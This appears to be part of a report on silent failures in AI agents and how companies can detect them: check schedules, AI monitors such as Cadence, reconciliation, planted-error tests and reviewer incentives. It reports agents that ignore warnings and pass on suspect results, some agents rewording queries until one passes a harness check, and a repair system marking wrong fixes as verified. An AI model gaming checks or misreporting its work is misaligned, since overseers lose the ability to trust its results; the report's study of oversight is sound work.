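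The test simulated the agent with a loading screen followed by prepared screenshots, and six of each participant's seven trials contained a planted mistake. People who expect a mistake nearly every time probably look harder than someone whose agent fails in 3% of tasks. At the assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, the agent would also finish only about a third of tasks without a mistake. When Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate in a 16-step task, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step at 70% but only a single check at the end at 99%. For an agent as reliable as the one in the running example, a check partway through would seldom save enough time to be worthwhile.

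The model counts only time, however. It leaves out what happens if the agent emails the wrong person or deletes a file, and Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes that a confirmation always finds the mistake, but in five of the 40 trials with the eight original participants, the person failed to identify a mistake that was there. For silent failures, this assumption is a bigger concern than exactly where the checks go, because randomly placed checks did almost as well in simulations when there were about the right number.

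### Checking more when a run is going badly

A fixed plan treats every run alike, but some runs need more attention. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, studied this with an AI monitor that reads a coding agent's recent steps and advises the agent. They divided SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues from real Python projects, into the 145 issues the agent had solved without a monitor and the 155 it hadn't. They then ran the agent again with the monitor checking in every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps.

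On issues the agent had failed before, it solved 23.9% with a check every 3 steps and 14.2% with a check every 15. On issues it had solved before, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, and sparse checks cut the amount of text the models processed by a third. So the best interval differed between healthy and failing runs. Some of the newly solved issues may have been solved more because the agent got a second attempt than because of the monitor, but luck doesn't easily explain the difference between the intervals.

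Nobody knows in advance which runs will fail, so the Cadence system uses the monitor's verdicts to set how often it checks. It starts with a check every five steps. If the monitor rates the run as on track, it offers advice and the next interval grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent seems stuck or is about to make things worse, Cadence discards the proposed step, has the agent try again and returns to five-step intervals.

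With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor, Cadence raised the share of solved issues from 17.0% to 42.3%. An ordinary monitor that gave advice every five steps reached 34.0%. Most of Cadence's advantage seems to come from discarding bad steps rather than from its timing. When Wang and colleagues let the monitor discard steps but checked at fixed intervals, the agent solved 45.7% of issues with a check every three steps and 42.0% with one every five, neither clearly different from Cadence's result. Cadence's adaptive schedule needed 5.9 checks per task, compared with 12.5 at three-step intervals and 8.0 at five-step intervals. A fixed interval of seven steps used slightly fewer checks than Cadence but solved only 33.3% of issues.

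Part of the gain also comes from a capable model supervising a weaker one. When the agent was GPT-5-mini, which solved 48.3% of the issues on its own, Cadence added only 4.7 percentage points.

This design can miss silent failures because a wrong run can look healthy. The monitor then reports no problem and the interval between checks grows, so the monitor checks less often on the run that most needs attention. Among 284 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the monitor had misidentified the underlying problem in 76, and another 23 ended before the first check. Monitors that look for fixed warning signs, such as repeated actions, also miss failures. One never intervened in 35 of the 152 runs that failed under its supervision, mostly because the agent had made a reasoning mistake that matched none of the monitor's rules.

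### When errors come in clusters

A recent mistake may itself be a reason to check more. An agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, then misread the next result because of that edit. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, published in November, model this with a *Hawkes process*, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones. With a single kind of incident, the rate at time t is:

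rate(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − s)

The baseline μ is the risk when nothing has gone wrong recently. The sum runs over past incidents, each at time s, and φ is the extra risk an incident adds, which fades over time. Yan and colleagues track two kinds of incident, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and let either kind raise the risk of the other.

They looked for such clusters in two sets of records. In logs from coding agents, they fitted their model to some sessions and used it to predict the timing of 52 incidents in 78 others. Knowing about earlier incidents improved the predictions by the equivalent of making each incident about 20% more likely under the model. Predictions also improved in a second data set, which had 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. The evidence is preliminary, because the incident labels are provisional and the team had explored the data before settling on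 the final test. Clusters can also arise without one error causing another. If some sessions are harder than others, an early mistake is a sign of a hard session, and correcting it won't make the rest of the session easier.

Yan and colleagues then trained a policy on simulated projects to decide when a human should take over, how carefully to check, and when to hand the work back. The policy tends to call in the human after a run of incidents and to return control as their effect fades. It scored better than leaving either the agent or a human in charge throughout. In runs that began with the agent in charge, the human was in control 46.4% of the time in the standard case. That share fell to 0.9% when each incident raised later risk half as much, and rose to 73.6% when the effect was one and a half times as strong. These figures come from a simulation that assumes human checking weakens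 the chain of errors.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave detection delay for future work. They expect that delay would let incidents accumulate before anyone takes over and might make continuous supervision more valuable. They add that the best policy would depend on how long the delay lasts compared with an incident's effects.

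For silent failures, this omission removes the information the policy depends on. Suppose an error raises the risk of further errors, and the effect halves every two days. By the time a supervisor learns of the error six days later, only an eighth of the extra risk remains to respond to. A supervisor who never learns of it sees a quiet period and checks less often. Delay also makes the latest period look the safest, as in the earlier example of a four-week-old incident log. A supervisor who set the level of checking by recent incidents would then reduce it for no good reason.

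Zhou and colleagues' model has a milder form of this problem. They suggest updating each step's success rate as the agent works, counting a step as a success if it went through without a correction. This rule would count a silent failure as a success.

A company can still check more after an incident, since a discovered fault is evidence however late it arrives. An absence of reports is weaker evidence for checking less, and only periods that somebody has inspected should count. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 60 inspected weeks without a fault just to show that λ is below 0.05. To justify doubling the interval from 2.2 weeks to 4.5, it would need to show that λ is no higher than 0.0125, which would take 240 such weeks.

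Waiting for that evidence costs only about $56 a week if λ has really fallen to 0.0125 and the company keeps inspecting every 2.2 weeks. Doubling the interval when λ is still 0.05 costs about $112 a week, and most of that loss does not appear in the company's accounts until somebody finds the faults.

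## Making failures surface sooner and cost less

A company can reduce its losses from silent failures by inspecting its agent's work frequently. It can also arrange the work so that failures show up without inspection or do less harm while hidden.

### Which improvement is worth the most

With a six-week delay and no review, silent failures cost the company in the running example $81 a task. Halving the delay would save $36 of that, and halving the $400 weekly loss would save the same amount, because the two are multiplied. Halving the silent failure rate would save slightly more, $40.50, because it also halves the number of $300 repairs.

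This ranking changes with the numbers:

| Improvement | One-off failures, six-week delay | One-off failures, one-week delay | Six-week delay and a filing at week 10 | Standing faults, six-week delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the delay | $36 | $6 | $128 | $58.50 |
| Halve the failure rate | $40.50 | $10.50 | $97 | $40.50 |
| Halve the weekly loss | $36 | $6 | $36 | $36 |

When failures surface within a week, repairs make up much of their cost, so preventing failures is clearly better than finding them faster. The filing column again includes the $20,000 correction for any failure still hidden after ten weeks. Halving the average time to discovery cuts the share of failures that reach the filing from 19% to less than 4%.

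In the last column, a new standing fault appears every 20 weeks on average and spoils ten tasks a week until somebody finds it. That comes to the same three bad outputs a week as before, and the same $81 a task. But finding a standing fault in half the time halves both the number of bad outputs and the time each one does harm.

Halving both the delay and the failure rate saves $58.50 a task, less than the $76.50 total from adding the two savings separately, because faster discovery is worth less when there are fewer failures to discover. The two may not be equally hard to halve, since the failure rate depends heavily on the model, which the company can replace but not modify.

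For one-off failures, each week taken off the average delay is worth $12 a task, so the company can estimate the value of almost any mechanism that reveals failures sooner. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Here that would be $10 a task, which is worth paying if monitoring shortens the average delay by at least six days.

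### Comparing results with an independent record

The company can also check all of the agent's work against the independent records it uses to check random samples, a practice called *reconciliation*. Every night, an airline could run a program that lists the refunds its agent agreed to, looks for each one in the payment processor's ledger, and sends any that are missing to an employee who can pay them. Running the comparison in the other direction would find payments that nobody had approved.

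The second record has to come from outside the agent's own system. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in every observed failure, the failing component described itself as working, and only wrong output or an outside audit revealed the problem.

Suppose a nightly comparison finds 80% of the company's failures within a day and the rest still take six weeks to find. The average delay falls to about 1.3 weeks, which is worth $56 a task, or $5,600 a week. The main ongoing problem is false mismatches. If a refund takes three days to appear in the ledger, the program has to wait three days before raising an alert, or it will flag every refund.

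Reconciliation fails when both records share a source. If the agent writes the ledger entries, a mistake will appear in both places and the records will match. Reconciliation also can't catch a refund that the agent paid correctly to a customer who wasn't entitled to one. Some outputs, such as a written summary, have no second record. Readers may be the best at catching errors in those, since people noticed most of the failures in Wu's system. The company should at least make it easy for them to report a doubtful result.

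### Alarms for events that don't happen

Most monitoring reacts to errors, so it misses jobs that never run. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 19 of 36 public incidents involving AI systems as silent. None of the infrastructure failures was silent, as one would expect if such failures set off ordinary error-rate alerts.

IBM had the other kind of failure with an assistant meant to learn from its past tasks. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) explain that one path through the code never called the function that saved new lessons, so the assistant's memory never grew. A 50-task evaluation found that memory made no significant difference, and the team learned only later that the evaluation had run with the bug. In a separate incident, a test program suppressed an error message. Every task stopped after a single call to the model, but the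 log still looked plausible. The team recommends requiring a minimum number of model calls per task and checking that the memory store grows.

To set up such an alarm, the company chooses an expected event and a deadline, and has a separate program send an alert if the event hasn't happened by then. The event should be the job's result rather than its start, because a backup job can start on time every night and still save an empty file. For that job, the program should check for a new file of about the usual size.

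An alarm for missing events has to wait longer when the events are irregular. If they arrive at random, an alarm that waits 4.6 times the average gap will go off falsely in about one gap out of a hundred. That wait is less than five hours for refunds that come in about once an hour. For something that happens about once a week, it is more than a month, and the alarm may be no faster than a customer's complaint.

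The alarm program can also stop running, as a monitoring script in Wu's system did for seven days. A second computer that sends an alert when the first one's daily message is missing can catch this, unless both depend on the same network or account.

### Starting with a small share of users

When the company changes its agent's model or instructions, it can give the new version a tenth of the tasks and leave the rest with the old one. A standing fault in the new version then spoils a tenth as many outputs each week, but it lasts longer because fewer people are in a position to notice it.

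The table applies this to the earlier fault that spoils one task in ten and draws a complaint for one bad output in ten.

| Tasks given to the new version | Discovery if complaints are immediate | Continuing cost | Discovery if complaints take four weeks | Continuing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 a week | 1 week | $2,000 | 5 weeks | $50,000 |
| 10 a week | 10 weeks | $20,000 | 14 weeks | $39,200 |

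With immediate complaints, the small release is ten times as expensive. The same number of bad outputs goes out before anyone complains, but the oldest do harm for ten weeks instead of one. With slow complaints, the small release costs only about a fifth less, and the company waits 14 weeks to discover the failure.

So a small release gives little protection if the company just waits for complaints, but it makes close checking affordable. Reviewing all ten tasks at $25 each costs $250 a week. If each review has a 70% chance of catching a bad output, the company will find the fault after about a week and a half, and on average less than one bad output will have escaped.

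A small release can still miss rarer faults. By the 3/n rule, 30 tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 10%. The company should also choose the tasks at random, because a version that works on easy tasks may fail on harder ones.

### Keeping the option to undo

Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages as examples of actions an agent can't reverse. A company using the agent can make some of these reversible for a while by moving deleted records to an archive or delaying payments until the next day. This reduces the damage from failures discovered in that time, though it doesn't make anyone discover them sooner.

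For silent failures, it is usually better, where possible, to use a result while keeping a way to reverse it than to hold it back, because use helps reveal the failure. If a payment waits in a queue for two days, nobody is likely to notice that it's wrong unless someone checks the queue. If the agent replaces a table of customer records and the company keeps the old one, employees start using the new table and may notice that customers are missing.

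How long to keep the old version depends on the delay. Suppose a failure costs an extra J dollars once the old version is gone, and keeping it costs k dollars a week for each task. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of m weeks, the best period is:

D = m × ln(pJ/(mk))

In the earlier example, the company kept backups for four weeks, and reconstruction would cost $20,000 if it discovered a failure after that. With a 3% failure rate, an average delay of six weeks before discovery and storage at $5 a week, the company should keep backups for about 18 weeks.

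An undo can itself do damage. Restoring an 18-week-old version of a table also removes every correct change made since then, and it doesn't reverse decisions people made using the faulty version.

### Planting errors to test a check

All of these mechanisms can stop working without anyone noticing, like the 67 empty checks in Wu's system. The company can find out by planting errors:

1. Choose an error that would do no harm, such as removing the ledger entry for a refund to a test account.
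2. Write down what it is and when to remove it, because a forgotten plant becomes a real failure.
3. Plant it without telling the people who handle the alerts.
4. Record whether an alert reaches someone who can act on it, and how long that takes.

The last step measures the check's detection probability and detection delay together. The sample will be small, though, so even a check that finds all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 15% of such errors.

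Planting errors also tests a check only against the kinds of failure someone thought to plant. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a monitor that learns rules from normal tool results, for instance that a price is never negative, and flags results that break them. On a set of faults based on published incidents, it detected only 46% of those outside its learned rules. Someone other than the check's designer should therefore choose which errors to plant.

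### When an agent ignores a warning

Detecting a failure helps only if someone acts on the alert, and agents often don't. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, published in November 2026, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi first tested 15 public research APIs, services that programs query for data. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and, without warning, returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. Eleven of the 15 failed silently on either a misnamed filter or another mistake, such as a mistyped date.

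The researchers built test services for which they knew every right answer, to see what agents do with such results. Agents had to count how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions. When a service had a silent fault, agents based on seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs.

A single wrong count looks like any other number, but a few extra queries can expose it. For any two conditions A and B, a correct service must satisfy:

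count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose 120 records are from 2020 and 30 of those are in French. A service that ignores the language condition returns 120 both for the French records and for the others, so the counts add up to 240 instead of 120. The *harness*, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, can send both queries itself.

An AI judge that saw the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. But its verdict was only advice, and the agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. Agents that received a warning from an early version of the check still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of cases. They had noticed the warning, since their average stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it.

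The agents seem to have had a strong habit of giving a number. When the instructions allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When the harness withheld the suspect count and accepted only counts that had passed the check, the result no longer depended on how each model responded to a warning. Wrong answers fell to 1.7%, and no model exceeded 4%.

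The harness has to hide suspect counts completely, and it needs good evidence to decide which ones to withhold. In one version, it rejected unchecked counts but left the suspect count visible. Some agents then kept changing their queries until one passed, and the worst model was wrong in 24.8% of runs. When the judge didn't see the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were wrong, even though the harness blocked whatever it flagged.

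Three GPT-5.6 models were no safer without a guard and gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs. A warning reduced this to 11.3% for one model, but the other two were still wrong more than half the time. Withholding reduced the error rate to 1.4% or less for all three.

The judge and the count check differ most in how often they raise false alarms. The judge flagged 13.9% of runs that had no fault. On the company's 100 weekly tasks, that would mean about 13 false alarms for every two or three real failures. The count check shouldn't raise a false alarm when a service applies its filters correctly, and the agents were right on 84.9% of fault-free tasks with or without it. Missing values or totals that change between queries can still break the equation. The equation held in all 25 live queries the researchers tried, but that is a small sample. The harness also uses rules learned from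 past results, but these raise more false alarms, so it only warns when a result breaks one.

Withholding rarely led to the right answer. In 95.8% of the faulty runs the agent reported that it couldn't determine the count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Withholding can still be worthwhile for a delegator, who learns of the failure on the first day. In the running example, doing the task by hand costs $200 and a silent failure costs $2,700, so withholding pays off if more than about 7% of the withheld results are wrong. At the judge's rates, about 15% would be. If failures surfaced after a week and cost $700, the threshold would rise to 29% and the company would do better to ignore the judge.

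The researchers also tried having the harness repair wrong counts. On six kinds of fault written after they had finished the design, the repair system returned a wrong count in 102 of 216 tests and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. Withholding counts instead of repairing them left 53 wrong answers, all from faults that the count check couldn't detect.

A simpler remedy is to reject any filter that isn't on the service's published list. When agents were given documentation for nine public APIs with one filter misnamed, 89.8% of their answers were wrong. Rejecting unlisted filters cut this to 21.0%, and most of the other answers were correct, because the agent learned of its mistake while it could still fix it.

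Warnings sometimes help. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests, a warning that listed other tools the agent could try raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%, and the gain disappeared when they removed the list. Perhaps a warning helps mainly when the agent has another way to get the answer.

### Do agents that check more make fewer mistakes?

An agent's habits may also matter. In a November study, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 106 agents the way epidemiologists follow groups of people. The agents, built on nine models, each worked through the same 20 data-analysis tasks and kept a notebook from one task to the next. Jiang and Colditz recorded whether each agent, without being told to, looked at the data before choosing a method, for instance to see whether the body-mass figures were in valid units.

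The agents checked on 76% of tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer on 30%. Each standard deviation of extra checking on earlier tasks was associated with 18% lower odds of a wrong or missing answer on the next one (interval 2% to 33%). If checking caused the difference, about 7% of the bad answers would have been avoided if every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did. A 7% cut in the company's silent failures would be worth less than $6 a task, far less than halving the delay.

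But checking may not be the cause. Jiang and Colditz adjusted for the model and the task, but the agents still chose how much to check. An agent that looks at its data may also keep better notes or read instructions more closely, and those habits could explain its better results. Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that they can't rule out such factors. An experiment that randomly told some agents to check would be better evidence, though it would measure the effect of telling agents to check rather than the effect of a checking habit.

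The agents also checked less often as they did more tasks, falling from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten. Bad answers still fell slightly, from 31% to 29%. The agents may have learned from their notes which checks they could skip, or the later tasks may have needed less checking. The study can't separate these explanations because every agent did the tasks in the same order.

The company could also catch some mistakes cheaply by running each task twice, for another $10, and looking into disagreements. When two agents based on the same model did the same task, only one was right in 19% of pairs. Given the 30% error rate, the second agent would have been right in roughly a third of the cases where the first was wrong. If the company's tasks were similar, this check would therefore expose at least about a third of the mistakes, but it would miss any that both agents made in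 the same way.

### Auditing old work with AI

A company can also use AI to search for failures in work that it accepted long ago. The company in the example delegates 1,200 tasks over 12 weeks, and about 16 silent failures are still hidden at the end. If an AI auditor finds eight of them, and each would otherwise have stayed hidden for another six weeks on average, the audit saves $19,200. If the auditor also flags 14% of the sound results, it raises about 174 alerts in all, and the audit pays only if investigating each one costs less than about $110. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise that limit to nearly $290. The company should leave out results that nobody uses any more, since finding a mistake in them saves little.

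Recent evidence comes mostly from software, where AI now finds bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude found such bugs while proving security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Auditors do much better when they know what requirements the work should meet. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break a program's intended rules, which seldom cause the crashes that automated tools detect. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 reviewed code containing 21 known bugs of this kind and found 11 from the code alone, but 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke. Better models narrow the gap. From the code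 alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A company that wants to audit work later should therefore save the original request and requirements with each result.

In the largest audit, human review became the bottleneck. By November 2, 2026, Claude had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some without outside review, and had fixed 629 of the vulnerabilities.

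Based on a comparison with May's figures in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the firms appear to have reviewed about 4,500 candidates in just over five months, while about 15,000 new ones arrived. At that pace, they would need roughly three years to review the rest, even if Claude found nothing more. Each of these faults still counts as undetected until a maintainer receives a report of it.

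The 94.2% figure probably makes the audit look more accurate than it is. Help Net Security reported that the candidates reviewed for the earlier figures were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that five findings in the data-transfer tool curl yielded one real vulnerability. In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of the findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A team that checked alerts in order of the AI's severity ratings would often start with the wrong ones.

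Even accurate reports take time to handle. The developer of radare2, a program-analysis tool that one person maintains as a hobby, received 372 reports in a single email. None turned out to be a false alarm, according to *Myths in R2Land* (2026), which the developer wrote under the name pancake. At an hour each, the reports would take more than nine working weeks. They came from a service that skips human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page explains that review protects maintainers from false alarms but delays the reports. Projects with enough people to check the findings themselves can receive them immediately.

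Repair is a separate problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six serious vulnerabilities. Few fixes closed every known way to exploit the flaw without changing the program's behavior. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a maintainer who trusted them would have replaced a known fault with a silent one.

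## When the person who delegates does not bear the late cost

The running example treats the company as one party that keeps the savings from delegation and pays for every failure. In most workplaces, though, an employee decides how closely to check an agent's result, and the employer or a customer pays if it is wrong. With a six-week delay, the $25 review prevents about $50 in losses per task for the company. Suppose the review takes $25 worth of the employee's effort, and the employee bears only a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus. Skipping the review then costs the employee $5 and saves $25, so the employee skips it. The review would be worthwhile for the employee only if failures stayed hidden for about 30 weeks, compared with three weeks for the company.

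### A worker who chooses how much to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this conflict. A worker chooses the probability x of giving a task to an AI system and the effort s to spend on checking the result. If the check finds a mistake, the worker redoes the task by hand. The probability that the final result is right is:

P = (1 − x)h + x[a + (1 − a)d(s)h]

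The worker gets the task right by hand with probability h, and the AI gets it right with probability a. The last term covers AI mistakes that the worker finds and corrects. If running the AI costs nothing, the worker's cost is:

cost = (1 − x)H + x[v(s) + (1 − a)d(s)H]

H is the cost of doing the task by hand, and v(s) is the cost of checking. The detection function d(s) starts at zero and rises with effort, but each extra unit of effort adds less. A common choice is 1 − e^(−αs), the curve used earlier for the thoroughness of a review. Huang and colleagues' worked example uses 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), a similar curve that is easier to solve. In both, α measures how good the worker is at finding the AI's mistakes.

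The worker and the employer both gain from a right result and lose from a wrong one, but by different amounts:

worker's utility = bP − ℓ(1 − P) − cost

employer's utility = BP − L(1 − P) − ξ × cost

In the worked example, b is 8, ℓ is 6, B is 14 and L is 12. A right result instead of a wrong one is therefore worth b + ℓ = 14 to the worker and B + L = 26 to the employer. The employer bears 30% of the worker's costs (ξ = 0.3). The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and each unit of checking costs 1.

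Delegating a task without checking the result makes a right result ten percentage points less likely than doing the task by hand. That is a loss of 1.4 for the worker and 2.6 for the employer. The worker saves effort worth H, so any worker whose H is above 1.4 is better off delegating unchecked. The employer gains only 0.3H from the saved effort. Since H can't exceed 5 in this example, that gain is at most 1.5, and the employer always loses from unchecked delegation.

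The table applies the formulas to four workers. Gains are relative to doing the task by hand.

| Cost by hand (H) | Skill at checking (α) | Worker's best choice | Right results | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.10 | Delegate without checking | 65% | 0.60 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0.34 | Work by hand | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | Delegate and check | 74% | 0.02 | −0.15 |
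| 1 | 1.00 | Delegate and check | 81% | 0.85 | 1.58 |

The workers in the second and third rows are almost equally skilled, yet one does everything by hand and the other delegates everything. The worker's utility is a straight line in x, so if delegating one more task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too, and the best x is always 0 or 1. A tiny change in skill can therefore move a worker from fully manual work to full delegation. Once the worker delegates, checking effort changes gradually with skill. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount of delegation, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch is less abrupt.

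A better AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A worker with an H of 1 who can't find the AI's mistakes would work by hand at 65%, but at 70% gains 0.3 by delegating without checking. The share of right results then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses 1.0. In this model, the worker delegates because they face different costs from the employer, not because they are lazy or overconfident.

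Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from records of clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician working alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. They infer from these figures that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's mistakes. That estimate illustrates the method but doesn't test the theory, because it rests on the clinician with AI getting just one more case right than the AI alone.

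### Leaving before the failure surfaces

The model covers a single task and has no dates, so what follows is an inference from it and not one of its results. A worker who leaves before anyone discovers a silent failure keeps the credit for a right result but bears none of the loss from a wrong one.

Suppose the detection delay and the worker's remaining time in the job both follow exponential distributions, with averages of T and N weeks. The chance that a failure surfaces while the worker is still there is:

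N ÷ (N + T)

The worker's stake in getting the task right, which was 14, shrinks by this factor. The next table is for the skilled worker from the last row above, with N set to 26 weeks, as it might be for someone on a temporary contract.

| Average delay | Chance the worker is still there | AI mistakes the worker catches | Employer's gain over manual work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 61% | 1.58 |
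| 6 weeks | 81% | 56% | 1.30 |
| 26 weeks | 50% | 42% | 0.42 |
| 104 weeks | 20% | 0% | −2.30 |

Past about 86 weeks, this worker stops checking altogether. The table keeps the employer's loss from a failure constant, but that loss would normally grow with the delay, so the true gap is wider. A six-week delay hardly matters to someone who expects to stay for ten years. The effect is largest for contractors, for managers who change posts every year or two, and for work such as forecasts and system design, where mistakes take a long time to show.

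A worker who leaves may still have some stake in the work because they care about colleagues or their professional reputation. The formula leaves this out, along with the opposite case, in which an employer blames whoever now holds the job.

### Why rare errors make attention expensive

An employer could simply pay people to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets more expensive as AI gets more reliable, a result that Knowledge at Wharton summarises as a "human-AI contracting paradox". A reviewer who earns a bonus for each right result will usually get it without looking, because the AI is usually right. Effort matters only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices. If the effort costs c and the bonus is R, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if:

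R × p × d > c

In the running example, a review costs $25 and finds 70% of failures. The bonus per right result then has to be about $357 if 10% of the agent's tasks fail, $1,190 if 3% fail, and $3,571 if 1% fail. All three amounts are more than the $200 it would cost to have a person do the whole task.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results and the worker doesn't mind risk, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. Paying only on a random sample of checked tasks doesn't help, because the bonus on each sampled task must be larger. More complicated rules can be cheaper, but if they depend only on accuracy, the payment must still rise without limit as errors become rarer.

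The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. A $1,190 fine for each wrong result would give the reviewer the same incentive at a much lower cost to the company, but few employees would accept such a contract. More realistically, the company could judge the reviewer on a large batch of work. Over 1,000 tasks with a 3% failure rate, a reviewer who never checks lets through about 30 failures and a careful one about nine, so the company can tell them apart once the failures have surfaced. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the counts would be about one and zero, too close to tell the reviewers apart reliably.

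Knowledge at Wharton lists three responses that can be rational for a company: delaying adoption, accepting the AI's occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A simple example shows how the third can be rational. Suppose a quick check costs the reviewer $2.50 in effort and finds 90% of mistakes, and each mistake that gets through costs the company $1,200.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per right result | Cost per task with checking | Cost per task without checking |
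| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $28 | $40 | $120 |
| 5% | $56 | $61 | $60 |
| 2% | $139 | $141 | $24 |

The company would choose the AI with a 10% error rate over the one with 5%, because its lowest cost with that AI is $40 rather than $60. But it would choose the 2% AI over both and leave the work unchecked. With these numbers, a more reliable AI costs the company more than the 10% AI only if its error rate is above about 3.3%. The company would also stop preferring the weaker AI if it could see whether people check the work and could pay them to do so.

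Some experiments support the idea that people check less when AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés each with different levels of AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse than those with the weaker one, according to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

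But supervision also disappoints for reasons other than falling effort. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who performed about as well with an AI tool as without it, even though the tool alone beat roughly three quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight and didn't account for those predictions being based on the same information they had, mistakes that higher pay for attention wouldn't correct.

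### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and a $25 review finds 70% of them, a bonus of about $714 per find is enough to cover the cost of reviewing. The bonuses cost the company $25 a task on average, however rare the AI's own errors become. Since the reviewer can't tell which tasks contain a planted error, the bonus gives them a reason to check every task carefully.

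This scheme also suits silent failures because the company knows the right answer to a planted task in advance. It can pay the bonus the same day instead of waiting months to learn whether a real result was right, so the scheme works even if the reviewer plans to leave soon.

A bounty of $1,190 for each real error found would also cost only $25 a task on average, but a reviewer would earn it about once in 48 tasks. The company would have to confirm that each reported error was real, because a large bounty tempts people to "correct" results that were right.

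Planted errors work only if they resemble the AI's natural ones. Otherwise, a reviewer can learn to recognise the planted errors, collect the bonuses and skip everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI made that people have corrected, but these exclude any mistake nobody has found.

### Why a company may leave work unchecked

A company can be in the same position as the employee if part of the loss falls on its customers or the public. Suppose the company in the running example bears only a quarter of the weekly $400 loss and its customers bear the rest. At a six-week delay, the $25 review prevents about $50 of harm, but only $12.60 of that is the company's. The company will skip the review unless failures stay hidden for at least 12 weeks. Delegation now stops being profitable for the company at a delay of 60 weeks, up from 15 when it bore the whole loss. At delays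 between 15 and 60 weeks, the company profits from each delegated task while the company and its customers together lose.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this argument to the whole economy. They assume that an agent takes over a task when it costs less than a human's wage, and that people can check the result only if verification costs less than some budget. The cost of verification is:

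cost to verify = wage × feedback latency ÷ experience

Feedback latency raises the cost of verification because, in their account, verifying a result includes being responsible for it until events show whether it was right. Someone who approves a venture investment, for example, is responsible for it for years. A more experienced expert can judge the outcome sooner, which lowers the cost. But if doubling an expert's experience triples the wage, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

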